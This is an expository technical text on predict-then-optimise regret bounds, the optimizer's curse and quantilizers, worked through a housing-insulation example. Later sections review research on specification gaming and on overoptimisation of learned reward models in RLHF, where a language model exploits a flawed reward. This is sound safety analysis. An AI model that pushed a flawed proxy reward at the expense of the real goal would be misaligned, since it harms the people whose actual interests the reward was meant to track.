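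For larger problems, the bound is often too loose to use. Suppose the agency can afford to insulate 100 of 1,000 candidate houses, each with an excess error of at most 0.0155. Two selections with no house in common are √200, or 14.1, apart, and the error vector has a typical length of √15.5, or 3.9. The bound on total regret is the product of these lengths, about 56, or 0.56 per insulated house. With money for 500 houses, it would be 0.25 per insulated house. A smaller budget loosens the bound per insulated house because the errors might be concentrated on the few houses that the agency selects or should have selected.

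Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, replaces the inequality with an exact formula. Imagine moving the cost vector in a straight line from its predicted to its true value and solving the problem again at each point. For a share s of the way, let w(s) be the best decision at that point. The regret equals

∫₀¹ (c − ĉ)·( ŵ − w(s) ) ds.

As the prediction moves toward the true value, no regret accumulates until the best decision first changes. For example, suppose the model predicts a saving of 0.45 for a house with a true average of 0.20, and the agency would pay 0.30. The error is 0.25. The decision changes when the saving has fallen by 0.15 to 0.30, which is 60 percent of the way to the true average. The remaining 40 percent of the error is 0.10, exactly what the agency loses by paying 0.30 for a saving of 0.20. The formula also holds for routes and other discrete decisions.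 It requires the true costs, so it explains where regret comes from but cannot certify a model by itself.

### Measuring the decision instead of the prediction

Since past data show every option's outcome, the agency can also measure the loss from its decisions directly. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, defined this *SPO loss* as the actual cost of the decision based on the prediction, minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight. For the agency's threshold, it equals |y − 0.30| if f(x) and the actual saving y lie on opposite sides of 0.30, and zero otherwise.

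The SPO loss compares each decision with the best choice in hindsight, which is a stricter standard than the choice f* would make. If a house with a true average saving of 0.40 turns out to save only 0.20, insulating it has an SPO loss of 0.10 but no regret. The average SPO loss is therefore at least as large as the regret, so any upper bound on it also bounds the regret. Suppose the SPO loss on the 2,000 held-out houses has a mean of 0.010 and a variance of 0.0006. The loss on any one house cannot exceed 0.70, so the empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.0145, less than an eighth of the 0.125 derived from squared error.

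For a fixed decision problem with complete records, this is usually the certificate to compute, but the bound from squared error holds for every threshold at once. If a contractor raises the price of insulation to 0.35, the bound of 0.125 still holds, while the agency has to recalculate the SPO loss. To certify several prices, it also has to divide δ among them.

Without a held-out set, a bound on the SPO loss has to cover the whole hypothesis class. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019) proved such bounds in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*. When S has flat sides, as in routing, some corner of S is always among the best decisions, so only the corners matter. For linear models that predict d costs from p inputs, the gap between average SPO loss on new cases and on the training data is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

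2ω √( 2dp·ln(nN²) / n ) + ω √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where N is the number of corners and ω the largest possible difference in cost between two feasible decisions. The number of corners is often exponential in the number of costs, but it enters only through its logarithm.

A five-by-five grid of crossings has 40 streets, and a driver going from one corner to the opposite one without turning back has 70 possible routes. With five inputs and 2,000 past trips, the margin is over three times ω, so it is vacuous. A million routes on the same number of streets would widen the margin by only half. But even with 70 routes, reducing it to a tenth of ω takes almost four million trips. Hoeffding's inequality on 2,000 held-out trips gives a margin of 0.027ω.

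The bounds improve if S has a curved boundary, like a ball, because the best decision then changes gradually with the predicted costs instead of jumping between corners. The decision is unstable only when the predicted cost vector is close to zero and its direction is uncertain. El Balghiti and colleagues assign a higher loss to such cases and obtain a bound that does not depend explicitly on the number of inputs or costs.

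### Surrogate losses

Even when SPO loss is what matters, it is hard to train a model by minimising it directly. Small changes to a prediction usually leave the decision, and therefore the loss, unchanged, and the loss jumps where the decision changes. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a training method that follows the slope has no direction to move in.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore introduced the *SPO+ loss*, a convex function that is never below the SPO loss. In the agency's threshold problem, a house that saves 0.50 has a net gain of 0.20 after the cost of insulation. Its SPO+ loss is zero if the predicted net gain is at least half the true one, which means a predicted saving of at least 0.40. Below 0.40, the loss rises linearly as the prediction falls. It is 0.10 at a prediction of 0.35, where the agency still insulates the house, and 0.30 at a prediction of 0.25,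 where the SPO loss is 0.20. For yes-or-no classification, SPO+ becomes the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise.

A surrogate is useful only if a nearly minimal surrogate loss guarantees nearly minimal regret. A *calibration function* gives an excess surrogate loss small enough to ensure a regret below ε. (It is unrelated to calibrated predictions, which agree with average outcomes.) For squared error, this excess loss is ε²/D². *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) attributes this result to Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan. To guarantee a regret of 0.01 from squared error alone, the agency would need an excess error of 0.0001, 155 times smaller than its current bound.

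For SPO+, Liu and Grigas proved a rate of order ε² if S has flat sides and of order ε if S has a suitably curved boundary. Both results restrict the distribution of costs. With flat sides, the density around the average cost vector must be at least some multiple of a normal density. Symmetry is not enough, as a counterexample with two costs shows. The actual cost vector is close to (9ε, 0) half the time and close to (−7ε, 0) otherwise, so the average is (ε, 0). A model that predicts (0, ε) leads to a decision with a regret of ε, yet its excess SPO+ loss goes to zero as the two clusters tighten.

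When the Rademacher complexity is at most of order 1/√n, these rates limit the regret of a model trained with SPO+ to order n^(−1/4) for flat-sided sets and n^(−1/2) for curved ones. Hu and colleagues give a bound of order n^(−1/2) for ordinary least squares on flat-sided sets. All these results assume that the hypothesis class contains the true average costs.

### Training for accuracy or for the decision

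Letting the decision influence the model is an older idea than the SPO loss. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2011), in *Machine Learning with Operational Costs*, added the cost of the resulting plan to the training objective, with a positive or negative weight. Varying that weight gave a range of plausible costs, which a manager could use to set a budget. Elmachtoub and Grigas made decision quality the training objective, and a large literature on *decision-focused learning* followed.

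The argument for training a model for the decision depends on the model being too simple. Suppose floor area x, uniform between 0 and 1, is the only input, the true average saving is x², and the agency fits a straight line. The line with the lowest squared error is x − 1/6, which exceeds 0.30 for every x above 0.467. The true average exceeds 0.30 only above 0.548, so the agency wrongly insulates the houses in between, and its regret is 0.0034 however much data it has. The line x − 0.248 crosses 0.30 at 0.548 and gives zero regret, although its excess error is 0.0121 instead of 0.0056. Training for the decision would find such a line.

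In the experiments by Elmachtoub and Grigas, the advantage of SPO+ generally grew as the model became less suitable for the data. On a shortest-path problem, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, a much more flexible method, even when the true relation was highly nonlinear. Liu and Grigas found a similar pattern for portfolios of 50 assets. All the training losses they tried did about equally well when costs were nearly linear in the inputs, but the decision-based losses did best when the relation was strongly curved.

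Hu and colleagues showed that the advantage reverses when the model is *well specified*, meaning that the class contains the true average costs. In their simplest example, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the true average cost is x, and the class contains the functions x − θ. Decisions lie between −1 and 1, and the model only determines where the decision switches from one end to the other. An error of θ in the switching point causes a regret of θ²/2. Least squares estimates θ with a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance, so its expected regret is σ²/(2n). In simulations with up to 2,048 cases, the regret of a model trained on decision cost fell only at a rate of about n^(−2/3), so eight times as much data divided its regret by about four, compared with eight for least squares.

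Least squares has the faster rate because it uses the size of every outcome, including those far from the switching point. A method that judges θ only by the decisions it produces cannot distinguish two values that lead to the same decisions on the sample. Hu and colleagues generalised this to any linear problem in which S has flat sides, using a margin condition on the gap between the best corner and the next best. Up to logarithms, and with a further condition that links pointwise to average error, regret falls as n^(−(1+α)/2) for least squares and n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for decision-based training. They also proved that no method can improve on the slower rate if it uses only the fact that the class of decision rules contains the best one. Without a margin condition, both approaches have bounds of order 1/√n.

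In their own experiment, on a grid with 40 streets, the true travel costs were degree-five polynomials in five inputs. With the right polynomial terms in the model, least squares had lower regret than SPO+. With a linear model in the raw inputs, SPO+ had lower regret, though it was still well above zero. A flexible kernel model trained by least squares had regret close to that of the correctly specified model, and lower than that of the same kind of model trained with SPO+. An organisation that can use a flexible model may therefore reduce regret more by improving the model's accuracy than by changing its training loss. Training for the decision has a stronger case when the organisation has to use a short scorecard that staff can check by hand.

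Later theory extends this division to nonlinear costs. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that with enough data and a well-specified class, training for accuracy gives lower regret at every quantile, not just on average. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, found that with a misspecified class, training for the decision reduces both of the largest terms in regret, though training for accuracy can still give lower regret when the class is nearly right. According to *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), when misspecification is severe relative to the noise in the data, training for the decision beats training for accuracy, and choosing the decision with the lowest average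 cost on the data, without fitting a distribution, beats both.

Minimizing squared error and minimizing regret overlap more than the dispute suggests. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) derives the gradient of regret from the gradient of squared error by removing the part of the error that doesn't affect the decision. Reducing squared error far enough also removes the error that causes regret.

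### Costs of training for the decision

A model trained for one decision may be wrong for another. If insulation costs 0.50 instead of 0.30, the line x − 0.248 no longer has an advantage, and both lines have a regret of about 0.001. The predictions from x − 0.248 are also poor estimates of savings, which matters if the agency shows them to householders. In a routing problem, multiplying all predicted costs by ten doesn't change the chosen route, so the SPO loss doesn't keep predictions at the right scale.

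Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, report such drift for three decision-based methods on a shortest-path problem. To limit it, they start with a model trained for accuracy and use the decision loss to adjust each prediction by at most a fixed percentage. With a limit of 10 percent, a prediction of 0.40 stays between 0.36 and 0.44. The original error bound still applies once the largest possible adjustment is added. If the agency's predictions have a root mean square of 0.40, the adjustment adds at most 0.04 to the root mean squared error, so the adjusted model's test error is at most (√0.0155 + 0.04)², or about 0.027. The method also works with models that have no usable slope, such as decision trees and simulators.

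Computation is a further cost, because most decision-based methods solve the optimisation problem again at every training step. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, avoid this with a change to least squares. For a linear objective, only the direction of the predicted cost vector affects the decision, and the loss from a bad decision is proportional to the length of the true one. Wan and Liu therefore scale each observed cost vector y to length 1 and weight its squared error by the original length:

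‖y‖ × ‖ f(x) − y/‖y‖ ‖².

For the agency's threshold, this replaces each house's net gain with its sign, +1 or −1, and weights the house by the size of that gain. A house that saves 0.80 counts fifty times as much as one that saves 0.31. The function that minimises this loss points in the same direction as the true average cost vector, so it leads to the same decisions.

Wan and Liu prove that regret is at most 2B√M times the square root of the excess loss, where B is again the length of the longest decision and M is the length of the longest cost vector. For a class of bounded capacity, regret is of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, and of order 1/n if S has a suitably curved boundary and the average costs stay away from zero. In shortest-path experiments, their method trained 4 to 100 times faster than other decision-based methods. Its regret was lower than that of the other methods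 when the linear model was nearly right and similar when it was not.

The bound assumes that the class contains the minimiser of the new loss, which is the average cost vector divided by the average length of the cost vectors. This ratio can be nonlinear even when the average costs are linear, so a class that suits least squares may not satisfy the assumption. Misspecified models are the main reason to train for the decision, and for them the experiments provide the support for the method.

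## Choosing the highest-scoring of many options

The regret bounds for thresholds and tariffs are useful because each decision has only a few options. Suppose instead that the agency can pay for one complete renovation and chooses whichever of 1,000 houses has the highest predicted saving. The bound for K options, √(2K × 0.0155), is then about 5.6, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 on this scale.

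A better proof would not fix this. Suppose the model predicts the true average saving exactly for 999 of the houses, and the best of these would save 0.9. The remaining house has a faulty record, so the model predicts a saving of 1 although the true value is 0. *Overestimation* is the amount by which a prediction exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. Here it averages 0.001 over the 1,000 houses. The excess error is also 0.001, far below the 0.0155 the agency has certified. Yet the agency renovates the one house with a wrong prediction and loses the 0.9 it could have saved.

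The average overestimation describes a house picked at random, but the agency picks by score, and the score includes the error. Searching for high scores favours houses with large overestimates, just as searching a hypothesis class for low training error favours functions that fit the sample well by chance. If the list grows to 10,000 houses with one faulty record, the average overestimation falls to 0.0001, but the loss is still 0.9.

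### The optimizer's curse

Even a model whose errors are pure noise tends to overestimate the option it ranks first. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 too high. This average excess grows to about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 equal options, 2.5 for 100, and 3.2 for 1,000.

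The excess is smaller when the true values differ, because noise then has less influence on which option has the highest estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, and the average excess is 0.54. At a spacing of three standard deviations, these figures are 98 percent and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

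The curse inflates the winner's score, so the agency will be disappointed, but the choice need not cause any regret, because all 1,000 houses could be equally good. If every prediction has normal noise of the same size, the curse also grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n) for n options. An excess error of 0.001 from such noise would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.032, and the highest score among 1,000 equal houses would be about 0.10 too high. When the same excess error comes from one faulty record, the highest score is too high by 1.

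A Bayesian correction removes the expected disappointment if the distribution of the errors is known. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. For example, suppose true savings are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the model adds independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The expected true saving of a house with score s is then

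0.30 + w(s − 0.30), where w = 0.10² / (0.10² + σ²).

With σ = 0.05, w is 0.8, and a score of 0.60 implies an expected saving of 0.54. If σ is the same for every house, the correction lowers high scores but preserves their order, so the agency makes the same choice with more realistic expectations. If σ varies, the order can change. A score of 0.65 with σ = 0.20 implies an expected saving of only 0.37, so the house with the score of 0.60 is the better choice. Ranking options by a lower confidence bound also favours the ones with more certain scores. Andrews and colleagues (2019) instead construct confidence intervals that remain valid for an option chosen because of its high estimate.

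The correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed, and a bound on test error does not provide that. The bound allows any pattern of errors with a small enough average, including one with a single very large error.

### The density-ratio inequality

A guarantee that covers every such pattern has to take into account how strongly the decision rule favours particular options. Let γ be the *reference distribution*, the distribution of options for which the agency has bounded the average error. In the example it gives each house a probability of 1/1,000. Let p(a) be the probability that the decision rule picks option a, and c(a) the overestimation of that option. The *density ratio* p(a)/γ(a) is the number of times likelier the option is under the decision rule than under the reference distribution. If this ratio is at most R for every option, then

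E_p[c] = Σ p(a)c(a) = Σ (p(a)/γ(a)) γ(a)c(a) ≤ R Σ γ(a)c(a) = R × E_γ[c].

Expected overestimation under the decision rule is therefore at most the largest density ratio times the average overestimation under the reference distribution. The bound holds when c(a) is nonnegative and the rule never picks an option that has zero probability under γ. Expected overestimation equals this bound if all the overestimation falls on the option with the largest ratio. In the example, always picking the highest-scoring option gives a largest ratio of 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which equals the actual overestimation.

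A *q-quantilizer* keeps the ratio lower by picking at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by score. This makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. With q = 0.05, the agency picks one of the 50 highest-scoring houses, and expected overestimation is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. The agency picks the house with the faulty record, which is among the 50, one time in 50, so the expected overestimation again equals the bound. If the other 49 houses would save 0.85 on average, the expected saving is 0.83.

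*Best-of-n sampling* draws n options independently from the reference distribution and picks the one with the highest score. It can pick option a only if at least one draw is a, which happens with probability at most nγ(a). The ratio is therefore at most n, and with n = 20 the expected overestimation is again at most 0.02. This method is practical when a program can sample options but nobody can list them all, as with the possible answers to a question.

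The agency may already be using one of these rules. If its waiting list of 1,000 houses is a random sample of the population, choosing the house with the highest score is best-of-1,000. If it has money for 50 of those houses and insulates the 50 with the highest scores, the average overestimation per insulated house has the same bound as for a 0.05-quantilizer, even though the agency chooses nothing at random.

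The agency's certificate is for squared error, and for that a different version is available. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_p[c] ≤ √( E_γ[(p/γ)²] ) × √( E_γ[c²] ).

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) applies this inequality to language models. The left factor is √(1/q) for a quantilizer and about √(n/2) for best-of-n. With the agency's value of 0.0155, expected overestimation is at most 0.56 for q = 0.05 and 0.40 for best-of-20. For best-of-1,000 the bound is 2.8, which is vacuous.

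If the held-out data contain enough high-scoring houses, testing the model on those is better. Suppose the agency fixes a score in advance that about 5 percent of houses exceed. Roughly 100 of its 2,000 held-out houses will score above it, and these are a random sample of the houses it would choose. If their prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the empirical Bernstein margin for the average error is 0.20, much less than 0.56. But only about two held-out houses would be in the top 0.1 percent. A more selective rule leaves fewer held-out houses to test on, so the agency has to rely more on the density ratio.

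### Quantilizers as a response to average error

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. The forum page *Quantilization* lists Taylor's posts on the idea from September 2015 and January 2016. Taylor was originally concerned about an AI system whose stated goal omits something its operators care about, and then showed that the same rule follows from a guarantee on average error.

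Suppose someone has a score g(a) for every option and knows only that its average absolute error under γ is at most k. They can also do nothing, which has a value of 0. They want the rule p with the highest expected value in the worst case. In that case no true value exceeds its score, because an underestimate would use up part of the allowed error without doing any harm. All the error falls on the option with the largest density ratio R, and the guaranteed value is

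E_p[g] − kR.

For a given R, we maximize the expected score by giving each option probability Rγ(a), the most the ratio allows, starting with the highest-scoring option and continuing until the probabilities add up to 1. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/R. The last step is to choose the q with the highest guaranteed value and to act only if that value is positive.

A PAC bound can supply k, so the model's test performance determines how selective the agency should be. Suppose the amount by which predictions exceed actual savings, counting only positive differences, averages 0.040 on the 2,000 held-out houses. This is what normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.008, so k = 0.048. (Noise in the outcomes can only increase this average, so k also bounds overestimation relative to f*.) If predicted savings are uniform between 0 and 1, the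 average score in the top fraction q is 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed saving is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

This guarantee is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k). The agency should therefore pick from the top 31 percent of houses, which guarantees a saving of 0.69. Picking from all houses guarantees 0.45, and picking from the top 5 percent guarantees only 0.015. If a better model reduced k to 0.001, the best q would be 0.045 and the guarantee would be 0.955.

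The best rule depends on the kind of error bound. If the agency knows only that the excess error is at most 0.0155, the best rule chooses each house with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. In the same example, this guarantees 0.64, slightly more than the 0.63 of the best quantilizer. If the model predicts a probability distribution for each option's value and the bound limits its average log loss, the best rule can exclude the highest-scoring options when their predicted distributions are too uncertain.

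Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied what happens under a weaker condition, which requires only that the scores exceed the true values by at most k on average. Large underestimates can then hide large overestimates. The best rule depends on how far true values can differ from the scores:

- If they can be at most a fixed amount above the scores but any amount below, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
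- If they can be at most c below the scores but any amount above, the best guarantee comes either from picking the highest score, which costs at most c, or from sampling from the reference distribution, which costs at most k.
- If there is no limit in either direction, only sampling from the reference distribution has any guarantee.

The agency avoids this difficulty by bounding overestimation directly, so underestimates cannot offset overestimates. The limit c is of little use here, because a prediction on the agency's scale can be too high by as much as 1.

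Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recordings of human play as the reference distribution. In one, the programs had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but their score rewarded leaning forwards. In all three games, programs that maximised the score did so at the expense of the real goal, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with imitating the human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one for which the theory provided a guarantee.

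### Objections to quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of reference distribution and do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Past insulation jobs are a natural reference for the agency because it has measured the model's error on them. The guarantee doesn't cover a material that appears in none of the records, however high the predicted saving. If the agency widened the reference distribution to include every conceivable renovation, it would need a new error bound for that distribution, and the model would probably be much less accurate there.

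Quantilizers also sacrifice performance when the scores are right. In the example with uniform scores, reducing q from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the average score by 0.02 and, with k = 0.001, raises the bound on overestimation from 0.02 to 0.10. The gain appears in every forecast, but the added risk may not become visible for years, so an organisation that has done well with one value of q will be tempted to lower it.

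The reason for recommending random choice, even to a housing agency, is that a fixed choice makes one option certain, however rare it was before. Carey points out that this also affects methods that maximise a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behaviour, because they still choose a single action. If the actions are continuous, the density ratio of that action is infinite.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If the agency makes ten separate choices with q = 0.05 and the errors add up, the bound on the total is ten times the bound for one choice. But if a harm arises only from a particular combination of ten choices, that combination can become 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, times as likely as under the reference distribution. This matters most for policies that act over many steps.

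### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

Much of the evidence on strong selection by a learned score comes from language models. A *reward model* predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, and use its scores to pick among a language model's answers or to train the language model to give higher-scoring ones. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model before this training provides the reference distribution.

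Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true value of the answers as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with six billion weights as the true values. Smaller reward models learned to predict these from up to 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues then selected answers by the smaller models' scores, with n as high as 60,000 in best-of-n sampling. The true value of the selected answers first rose and then fell, although the scores kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference distribution, they fitted the curve

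true gain = αd − βd²,

which peaks at d = α/(2β). Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with d ln d in place of d². Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

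The optimizer's curse alone cannot produce such a fall if true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. The expected true value then rises by w, the factor from the Bayesian correction, for each unit increase in the score. Because w is positive, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, even if the score is partly luck. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors have some other distribution or something besides noise is involved. The true value can fall while the score rises only if overestimation grows faster than the score, as happens when selection reaches the faulty record.

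A fall in the true reward is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on substitute rewards that differed from the true ones, in small simulated environments such as grids with rewards in certain squares. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. They explain this by treating the possible behaviours as a solid with flat faces and each reward as a direction. If the angle between the true and substitute directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the substitute direction at first increases both rewards. At the surface, the agent can increase the substitute reward further only by moving along a face, which may lower the true reward.

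If the angle has a known upper limit, their method calculates when to stop. Stopping then prevented the fall in every case, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

In RLHF, developers usually limit the search for high scores by penalising KL divergence from the reference distribution. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on true value as stopping training early, but warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

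KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the options that the rule picks, so it can be small even when a few options have become far more likely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence of best-of-n sampling is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier work had treated as exact. For n = 20, this bound is 2.05. In the example with 1,000 houses, best-of-20 picks the faulty record at most 2 percent of the time, but another rule with a divergence of 2.05 could pick it 39 percent of the time. When only the average overestimation is known, a limit on KL divergence therefore protects much less than a limit on the density ratio.

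It works better if large errors are extremely rare. For any t > 0,

E_p[c] ≤ ( KL(p‖γ) + ln E_γ[e^(tc)] ) / t.

The exponential weights large errors so heavily that its average is moderate only if they are very rare. If the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, choosing the best t bounds the expected error by σ√(2KL). Mroueh and Nitsure prove in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain in score is also at most of order √KL if the scores under the reference distribution have similarly thin tails. They also show that overestimation reduces the gain in true reward.

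Without thin tails, the protection can disappear completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors make the scores heavy-tailed, a rule can achieve an arbitrarily high expected score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference distribution, while the true value is no better than under that distribution. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising the probability of scores above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds about 20 to the expected score. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, although the density ratio for these options is ten million.

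Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true values, and true values have no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the expected true value without limit. The two reward models they examined seemed mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They doubt that errors are independent of true values in practice. The agency's scale rules out heavy tails because no error can exceed 1, but if it measured savings in kilowatt-hours, the house with the heated swimming pool could cause heavy-tailed errors.

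Tang and colleagues bound the difference between measured performance after RLHF and performance under the true reward. Their bound has three parts: sampling error from testing on a limited number of questions and answers, the reward model's error under the new distribution of answers, and an error from cutting off extreme values in the KL penalty. Only the sampling error shrinks with more test questions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the reward model's error, but computing that bound requires the mean squared distance between the reward model and the true reward, which comparisons of answers do not measure directly. Collecting new comparisons of answers like those the trained model now gives helps by reducing the density ratios. The agency could similarly inspect some high-scoring houses before committing its money.

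How far selection should go also depends on how much data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider answers with independent, normally distributed true values. If every answer is a possible response to every question, m comparisons limit the achievable gain to

σ√( 2 × min{ KL, ln(1 + 2m) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values. The comparisons involve at most 2m answers, and the best of N independent normal values is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. The same formula describes the growth of the optimizer's curse. A KL divergence much above ln(2m) therefore cannot increase the achievable gain, though it can increase the overestimation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises the limit set by the data by only 37 percent.

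In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-weight model as the source of true values, the best gain from selecting among up to 8,192 answers closely followed √(ln m). For the smallest reward model, a curve in ln m fitted about equally well. The close fit is more surprising than the theorem because the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside them, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to another.

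### When the target leaves something out

So far, the true value has meant the average of the recorded outcome. A model can predict this outcome perfectly and still lead to bad choices if the outcome omits something that matters. Suppose the renovations that save the most energy also seal houses so tightly that mould grows. The agency would choose them even if it knew f* exactly. More records could improve its estimate of energy savings but would not account for the mould.

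In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth analyses this problem with a model from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The true value depends on several features of the world, but the target includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them. Under these assumptions, maximising the target drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used for an omitted feature could increase the target instead.

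In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, but the target is x alone. Neither feature can be below 0, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best true value is about 6.64, with x and y both about 3.32. Maximising x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is a fall from 6 for someone who starts with 3 of each, but a small improvement on 4 for someone who starts with 2 of each.

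Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which maximising the target eventually does harm. Neth objects that it excludes any true value with a lower limit and predicts harm only if omitted features can fall far enough. Neth proposes two replacement conditions. First, if every best state of the world has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, maximising the target cannot reach a best state. Second, if some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one, maximising the target eventually makes things worse than they are now. Both results describe only the end of the process, so they do not predict how soon the harm begins.

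The remedies for incomplete targets require information that the target lacks. One proposal is to keep updating the target to include the features that currently matter most and least. This requires measuring all the features, and anyone who can do that has little need for a simplified target. Neth finds it more plausible to stop as soon as things get worse overall, which requires only a rough sense of whether they are improving. That may work for a housing programme that grows over several years, but not for a single irreversible choice.

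The density-ratio inequality also applies to omitted harms if c(a) includes them. The agency cannot get a value of k for these harms from its test error, because the records contain only energy savings. The agency would have to inspect a random sample of insulated houses and estimate the average damage from damp and mould. If that damage averaged 0.002 per house on the savings scale, insulating the 5 percent of houses with the highest scores could cause average damage of at most 0.04 per house.

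## Sequences of decisions

So far the agency's choices have been separate, because renovating one house did not change the next. Now suppose the agency renovates each house in stages, one measure a year. A new boiler saves less once the walls are insulated, and sealed windows may make ventilation necessary, so this year's measure changes what is worth doing next year. It also changes the houses the model has to make predictions about, and an error bound for the houses in the old records may not cover the renovated ones.

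The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. The *state* s is everything relevant about the house at the start of a year, including the work already done. The agency takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1. The house then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A *policy* π assigns an action to every state. The process either stops after a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* T, or continues with a *discount factor* γ below 1, which makes each year's reward count γ times as much as the previous year's. With discounting, the *value* of a policy from state s is

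V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

and V*(s) is the highest value that any policy can achieve. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10 percent chance each year that the process ends.

### Errors in estimated values

Suppose the agency knows the rewards and the transition probabilities, but there are too many states to compute V* exactly, so it uses an estimate V̂. Its *greedy* policy takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if V̂ is within ε of V* in every state, the greedy policy's value is below the optimum by at most

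2γε / (1 − γ).

For the proof, let L be the largest loss in any state and z a state where it occurs. Let a be the best action at z and b the greedy one, and let E_a and E_b be averages over the next state after each action. Since b has the highest estimated value,

r(z, a) + γE_a[V̂] ≤ r(z, b) + γE_b[V̂].

Replacing V̂ with V* changes each side by at most γε, so

V*(z) = r(z, a) + γE_a[V*] ≤ r(z, b) + γE_b[V*] + 2γε.

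The greedy policy's value at z is r(z, b) plus γ times its expected value from the next state. Subtracting this from both sides gives L ≤ 2γε + γL, because the expected loss from the next state is at most L. Solving for L gives the bound.

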